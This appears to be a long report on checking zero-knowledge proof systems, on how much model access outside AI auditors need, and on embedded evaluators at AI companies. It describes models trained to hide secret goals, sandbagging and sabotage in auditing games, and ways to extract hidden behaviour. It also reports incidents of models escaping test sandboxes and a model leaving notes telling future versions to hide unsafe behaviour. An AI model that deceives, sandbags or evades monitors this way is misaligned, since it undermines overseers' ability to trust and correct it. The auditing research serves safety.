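Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, ran six automatic tools on 70 real vulnerabilities in programs written in Circom, a common language for zero-knowledge proofs. Eighteen of these were mistakes in translating a program's logic into equations, like the one above. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, the tools together found 32 of the 70 vulnerabilities (46%). On complete projects, which are what an auditor normally receives, they found 11 of the 56 vulnerabilities whose projects still compiled (20%). The tools often crashed or exceeded the ten-minute limit. In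 both settings, they missed all six faults in a circuit's basic design.

The researchers did not count false alarms, so the tools may be more troublesome to use than these figures suggest. Circom is also the language these tools support best, so results for other languages could well be worse.

They also surveyed 36 developers and 12 auditors. About four in five in each group relied on reading code by hand. Most respondents thought tools covered missing equations adequately, but only 15% thought the same about faults in the proof system itself, and 60% considered those faults hard to find manually. More than 80% of each group were at least somewhat concerned about the parts that people still have to trust after formal verification. Auditors said that explaining a tool's guarantees and limits to clients often took considerable effort.

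Formal verification could close some of these gaps, but so far it covers only isolated components. Kolozyan and colleagues looked at zero-knowledge virtual machines, which can prove the execution of ordinary programs, and found none with a formal proof covering the whole system. Several existing proofs cover code that its developers have since replaced.

A bug in the software that translates a program into equations can also make the equations faulty, even if the programmer wrote everything correctly. Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested four such toolchains for these bugs. They ran a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then combined the first input with the second output and a mixture of the intermediate values from both runs. This combination is false by construction, so a correct toolchain must reject it.

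One of their test programs, written in the language Noir, multiplied a point on a curve by the input. It returned 123 if the result was a special point called the point at infinity, and 42 otherwise. The input 0 should give 123, and the input 1 should give 42. The team kept the input 1 and its coordinates, but took the "is infinite" flag and the output 123 from the run with input 0. Noir accepted this combination because its equations fixed the coordinates but did not connect them to the flag. Someone cheating could therefore set the flag to anything.

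The team found 13 bugs across all four toolchains, and 7 of them affected soundness. One soundness bug in Noir earned a $70,000 bounty. An earlier method that tests only honest runs, given the same amount of computing, found none of the soundness failures that dishonest runs had exposed.

Neither study tested FlashProve, but their results give a good reason not to accept a new proof system based only on test runs with an honest prover. They also show that checking one requires someone who understands both the cryptography and the ways a prover might cheat.

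### The Swiss Post voting system

In 2019, Swiss Post planned to offer an internet voting system, built with the software company Scytl, that would let people check an election's outcome mathematically. The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could connect them to voters, and produced a zero-knowledge proof that the shuffle had not changed any votes. The system had been going through official certification, and in February Swiss Post promoted a bug bounty for outside researchers.

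The researchers who found the flaws worked outside that programme. Sarah Jamie Lewis was at Open Privacy, a Canadian research society, and Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague were academics in Belgium and Australia. They considered the bounty's disclosure terms restrictive, according to Tech Monitor. Lewis (2019) recalls that they decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreement and contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy.

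*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 12 March 2019) showed that an insider could alter votes in Swiss Post's voting system and still produce a proof that passed verification. The fault lay in the system's commitments, which should fix a value without revealing it. In simplified form, the system committed to a value m by choosing a random number r and publishing gᵐhʳ, where g and h are public numbers. This is safe only if nobody knows the number t for which h = gᵗ. Swiss Post's code created h by choosing t at random and computing gᵗ, so whoever ran the code could know t.

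Suppose t is 2, and the insider commits to the value 3 with the random number 4. The published number is g^(3 + 2 × 4), which is g¹¹. The insider can later claim to have committed to the value 1 with the random number 5, because 1 + 2 × 5 is also 11. Since the published number matches both values, the insider can swap votes during the shuffle and nobody who checks the proof will notice.

The team then found a second flaw. A prover normally has to answer a question it can't predict, which many systems generate by hashing the prover's earlier messages. If the hash omits part of the claim, a cheating prover can choose that part after seeing the question. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, uses this weakness to build false proofs of decryption. A cheating server could have turned valid votes into nonsense and "proved" that it had decrypted them correctly.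 The team's *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* describes essentially the same attack, carried out by a cheating program on the voter's side.

*How Not To Prove Your Election Outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed analysis of the affair, blamed mistaken implementations of cryptographic components rather than the underlying mathematics. The researchers therefore needed to see the code, since checking the design on paper would not have been enough.

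Being able to read the code does not guarantee that anyone will find a flaw quickly. The cryptocurrency Zcash has public source code and gets plenty of attention from cryptographers, but according to Kolozyan and colleagues, a flaw that could have let attackers counterfeit coins in its largest private pool went unnoticed for years.

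## How much model access, data and compute an outside checker needs

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for the explanations that interpretability tools produce. An explanation can be clear and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what produced the model's answer. For example, a tool might report that a lending model turned down an applicant because of a low income, when the model had responded to the postcode. The explanation sounds sensible, so an auditor who only reads it has no reason to object.

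To test the tool's explanation, the auditor can change the activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) in the part of the model that supposedly represents income, and see whether the decision changes. This requires access to the inside of the model and can take a lot of computation. Testing one part on 1,000 applications takes 1,000 extra runs of the model, and testing 10,000 parts on the same applications takes 10 million. An auditor without such access could still change the income on the application and resubmit it. That would show whether income affects the decision, but not whether the tool had found the right mechanism.

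Researchers can also test the tools by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and then seeing whether other people can find it. These experiments are now the main evidence on how much access an auditor needs.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from software testing to describe access. Suppose someone has secretly instructed a chatbot to deceive its users. A user asks whether Bishkek is a city, and the chatbot replies that it is a traditional dish.

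| Access | What the checker gets | What it can reveal about the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The answer is false, but it could be a lie or a mistake |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as output probabilities | The model also gave the right answer a high probability |
| White-box | The weights and all the activations | The activations resemble those from other lies, and changing them changes the reply |

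Researchers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training the model further, as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model.

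Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor could have a model's weights and still not know how the developer trained it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude the secret goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught Claude about 52 invented biases in these programs, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They also trained Claude to hide the goal when people asked about it.

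Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, spoke of human teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

This result suggests that deeper access helps, but the winners had both the weights and the training data, so it doesn't show which of the two they needed. One effective technique, which required neither, was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had learned not to reveal its secret when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes did so when writing as the user. An auditor who controls the prompt format can use this technique, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer that control.

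Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports on AI agents playing the same game. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

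A much larger test was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was correct.

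| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that prompted the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that altered activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

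The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but they often made the agent do worse on the hardest ones. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results or failed to turn it into a guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a human expert might get more out of the same tools.

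A tool's value also depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box methods helped an agent find a racial bias that researchers had planted in clinical models. One of the three, which alters activations, made the agent less successful at finding an age bias.

An outside checker may fail even with good access and plenty of time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with five models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors could examine the models' activations. After 160 person-hours, they had judged only one of the five models correctly and had wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five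 right. This was a single team, and its opponents had designed the models to fool it, but a dishonest developer might do the same.

Models that don't hide their behaviour are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher at Anthropic, working with an automated auditing agent, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries left out clear evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the most suspicious transcripts. An outside auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model is hiding its behaviour, so can't tell whether two hours will be enough.

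### Exchanging access for data and compute

Auditing games compare a few fixed levels of access. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a way to measure whether an auditor could make up for poor access with more data or computing power.

They use a small neural network, called a probe, as a simulated auditor. The probe receives whatever an auditor with a given level of access would see, and it produces a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers know the right answers, so they can train the probe on some cases and score it on others. They vary three resources:

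- Access starts with the model's output, then adds raw scores or probabilities, and then adds the hidden layers one at a time. Hidden layers are the stages of computation between input and output, and the probe gets those closest to the output first.
- Data is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by the number of adjustable values (parameters) in it.

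The researchers test each combination 64 times, then draw level curves through the combinations that perform equally well. If a curve runs from high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If it runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't help.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
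| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | The first hidden layer |

**Fairness.** If a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, its fairness gap is 0.20. For probes of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The auditor mainly needs enough outputs. An auditor who simply counts approvals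 among 50 people from each group has a standard error of about 0.10 if the approval rates are near one half, and needs four times as many people to halve it.

**Manipulation.** In this case, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query about one applicant with the model's response to a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. The probe's score (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

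With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data and compute it had. On average, access to the raw score behind each decision added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of which applicant the model actually assessed. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

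These figures assume a careful cheat, who picks a substitute about whom the model is roughly as confident as it is about the original applicant. When the researchers instead used the most similar applicant with the opposite decision, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection, because the model was always close to undecided about these substitutes.

**Lies.** The third task used transcripts in which a language model says whether a simple statement is true, as in the Bishkek example. In some of them, hidden instructions told the model to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not those instructions. With the largest probe, the average scores for the four models were:

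| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Word probabilities as well | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

An auditor with 560 transcripts and their word probabilities scores 0.847. An auditor who sees only the text needs about 1,800 transcripts to reach a similar score (0.850). If a developer refuses to reveal the probabilities, the auditor could ask for roughly three times as many transcripts instead.

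Access to a hidden layer is much harder to replace with more data. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and their word probabilities scored 0.904, while one with only 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.924. Mistral's model was an exception. There, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.883 and 180 with one hidden layer scored 0.884, so an auditor could make up for the missing layer with about 17 times as much data. Less data might have been enough if it had been more varied, since the largest sets added new transcripts about the same few hundred statements. Compute was a poor substitute for either data or model access. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

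The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, the model gave a different answer to a multiple-choice question when the user announced a harmful purpose. Probes with full access did no better than guessing on two of the three models tested this way, and probes given only word probabilities did somewhat better. The full-access probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which this test did not include. An auditor who bought a detector because of its 0.99 score could be badly misled.

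The study's first two tasks used classifiers that took only five inputs and learned from artificial data, so they are a weak guide to commercial models. All the scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might get more out of the same resources. In the manipulation task, for example, the probe evaluated each response separately, whereas a human auditor might compare the answers for many similar applicants and notice inconsistencies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a given level of access is enough for a task than that a lower level is not enough.

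### The dispute over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones will cause trouble. They can't study the model separately from the filters around it, and may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box auditors can use the model's gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output, to search for failures more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display.

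*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about what the system actually does, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. The answer may depend on the task. A fairness audit might need only outputs, while an auditor who suspects the developer of swapping responses would want access to the hidden layers.

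Developers worry that giving evaluators access could expose trade secrets and private data or let others copy their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator could use output probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients could reveal some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Training data can include personal information. Black-box access also has risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used it to extract training data or to train a cheaper imitation of a model. Developers already accept these risks when they sell access to the public.

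One compromise is to let auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, and it supports nearly all the techniques that full access does.

The lie-detection results suggest that an auditor could work with less than the model's weights. The first hidden layer added 0.13 to the average score, and each later one added 0.01 or less. For each reply, the researchers averaged the first layer's activations and compressed them to 256 numbers before giving them to the probe. Sharing these numbers would presumably reveal far less than sharing the weights. But the auditor would have to trust that the numbers came from the model, and a developer willing to swap responses could swap the numbers too.

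A rule giving every auditor the same access would suit few of them. Even among the four language models, the average score from text alone, using 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, so a requirement based on one model could be too lax for another. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit.

### Levels of access and time limits

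The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
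| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how well the safety filters perform | A model with much greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A major advance, or a release that depends on the results |

They treat the time allowed as a separate matter, and the code is more specific about it. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Published figures are usually much lower. A compilation by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, includes these:

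| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did much of the research for this list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody has published, so it can't show how long evaluations typically last. But most of the figures come from developers' own reports, and developers have little reason to understate how long they let outsiders test.

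Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Deeper access would probably not have solved that problem, since white-box tools also take time to set up and interpret.

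Longer evaluations require developers to spend more time supervising the evaluators and may delay a release. The model can also change during the 20 days, so the evaluators may have tested a version quite different from the one the public gets.

### The compute gap between industry and academia

Academics could spend longer on a model than a hired evaluator with a deadline, but they have far less computing power than the companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. In the early 2010s, academic labs built about 65% of those in the top quarter for computing power. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%, and in 2022 teams of only industry researchers built 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

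Those figures end in 2022 and concern building models, which usually takes far more computing power than checking them. Goyal and colleagues' computing times are a more recent guide. They used 1.2 hours of graphics-processor time to run all 5,432 Llama transcripts through that 70-billion-parameter model and record its probabilities and activations. Their main experiments for all three tasks took about 3,700 hours, but most of that went on testing hundreds of combinations of resources 64 times each, and a real auditor would need only one combination. Many universities could afford such an audit.

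Other checks cost much more. A privacy audit may require many training runs, and METR's Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits. Outsiders can rarely pay for work on that scale without public funding or help from the developer.

The shortage of computing power also affects which models academics study. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers about BERT and its relatives at a leading AI conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Researchers could study BERT without paying to train it. The four language models that Goyal and colleagues studied also have public weights. To run the same experiment on a closed model, the team would have needed the developer's permission, however much computing power it had.

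## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside a company and have access to its internal systems as well as its models.

### Why evaluators asked for inside access

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and a model that worked against its developers could do serious damage in that time, for example by running copies of itself without authorisation or tampering with the training of its successor.

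Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Anthropic has also had failures during internal testing. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, and had got into other organisations' real systems.

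Some failures appear even earlier, during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily have missed this.

Many safeguards are also internal software, and testing the model doesn't test them. Suppose a company uses a monitor, a program that watches what AI agents do and raises an alarm if they misbehave. An evaluator working remotely could send the monitor sample transcripts and find that it catches 95% of harmful actions. But if the company has connected the monitor to only 80% of its agents, and the rest misbehave just as often, the monitor will catch only 76% of harmful actions overall. To discover this, the evaluator needs a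 list of all the agents the company runs. The evaluator also needs to know what staff do when the alarm goes off.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier joint work. An evaluator inside the company can read records of the model's ordinary work, where there is less to suggest a test.

Even a well-resourced government body can struggle to test an AI company's protections from outside. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of those protections, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the problem was fixed.

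Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring software on site and found faults in it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

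### From pledges to agreements

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised them "employee-like access".

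The White House accord followed on 29 September. Six companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a sign that no government regulation was coming for now. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would have or how they would report.

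A company could therefore arguably keep its pledge under the accord by giving one evaluator one narrow task. Altman's promise was much more demanding.

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, in negotiating terms, had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

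### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators inside the company because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. It says some of this information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, but it can show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

How much an evaluator sees, and how freely it can publish, depends on its tier:

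- **Tier 1:** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Tier 2:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but evaluators can challenge these in public.
- **Tier 3:** Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in tier 2.

METR is in tier 3. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

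Keeping the architecture secret protects Anthropic from competitors, but it could also hinder an assessment of a model's risks. For example, knowing the architecture would help an evaluator work out how much a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Reuters cites a person familiar with the negotiations who described this conflict as a key sticking point.

SecureBio is in tier 1. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio's policy is not to let developers remove unfavourable results, but in this tier Anthropic could refuse to approve publication at all. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. This could be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid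 annoying Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI made a separate agreement with each organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI offers the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

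**Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Evaluators can get evidence about the second claim from the finished model, but they need internal records to test the others. For the first claim, for example, Apollo Research can check training records to see whether the model received high rewards for deceptive answers.

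METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, query checkpoints, and read the model's training transcripts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

**Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

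**Transluce**, a research lab that evaluates AI models, can use only models, safety documents and contacts that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### How the terms compare

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI are the same size, but they work under quite different conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the OpenAI arrangement as a pilot, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) gives some of Anthropic's terms.

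| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Timing | In place by 15 October 2026 | Four months, announced on 16 November 2026 |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Code, data, training records and checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
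| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees selected by OpenAI, though Apollo Research can suggest others |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |

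The limits on using what employees say could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer informally tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the evaluation's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but might not know how serious it was.

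This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer's casual remark can be wrong. But it also makes it hard for evaluators to report problems that left no records, which are the problems they most need to ask people about.

Evaluators have gained stronger publication rights over the year. METR needed developers' approval to disclose non-public information in its spring risk report. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. METR can now tell readers when it disagrees with Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo Research can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions.

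These rights don't give readers the missing evidence, but they make it harder for a company to mislead readers with redactions. If a report lists only two minor faults, readers will probably assume that there were no others. They know to be careful if the report also includes the fact that the company removed a section on monitoring and the evaluators objected.

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics objected that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said the company was treating evaluators like contractors hired for specific tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each organisation.

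Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought all four organisations were good choices, but he agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge.

A narrow scope can help, because six people have a better chance of answering four specific questions in four months than of deciding whether OpenAI is safe. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, and a serious problem could lie outside them.

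The restrictions on contact are harder to defend. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells an NPR report, describes the objections of Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Evaluators can have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and they have to involve management to talk to anyone else. They also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees might mention problems informally. Von Arx thinks unrestricted interviews are valuable because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

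OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for a statement about something they have learned informally.

The terms vary because there is no standard, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI chose stricter terms than Anthropic had announced a month earlier. Anthropic's agreement suggests that a developer can be more open and still control its most sensitive information.

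Both companies choose their own evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. A company could use this power to keep out people who might leak secrets, or people who are likely to be critical. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which it was doing.

Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator drew particular attention because the two companies already had a joint business group. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not yet settled, and has been discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. It describes its partnerships, other than the one with METR, as early-stage.

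Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises a more basic objection to Anthropic's agreement with METR in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomed the agreement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

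If Apollo Research's six evaluators work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI between them. That is more than four times as long as NCC Group spent reviewing WhatsApp's service, and almost 30 times as long as the Hugging Face investigators spent at OpenAI's offices. Those investigators were studying a single incident, but they still had to leave most of their reading to unreliable AI agents. A team that covers training, testing and internal use will have much more to read, so Krell is probably right that it will have to leave a lot unexamined.

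### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the three researchers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. Wang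 warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in a public letter. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

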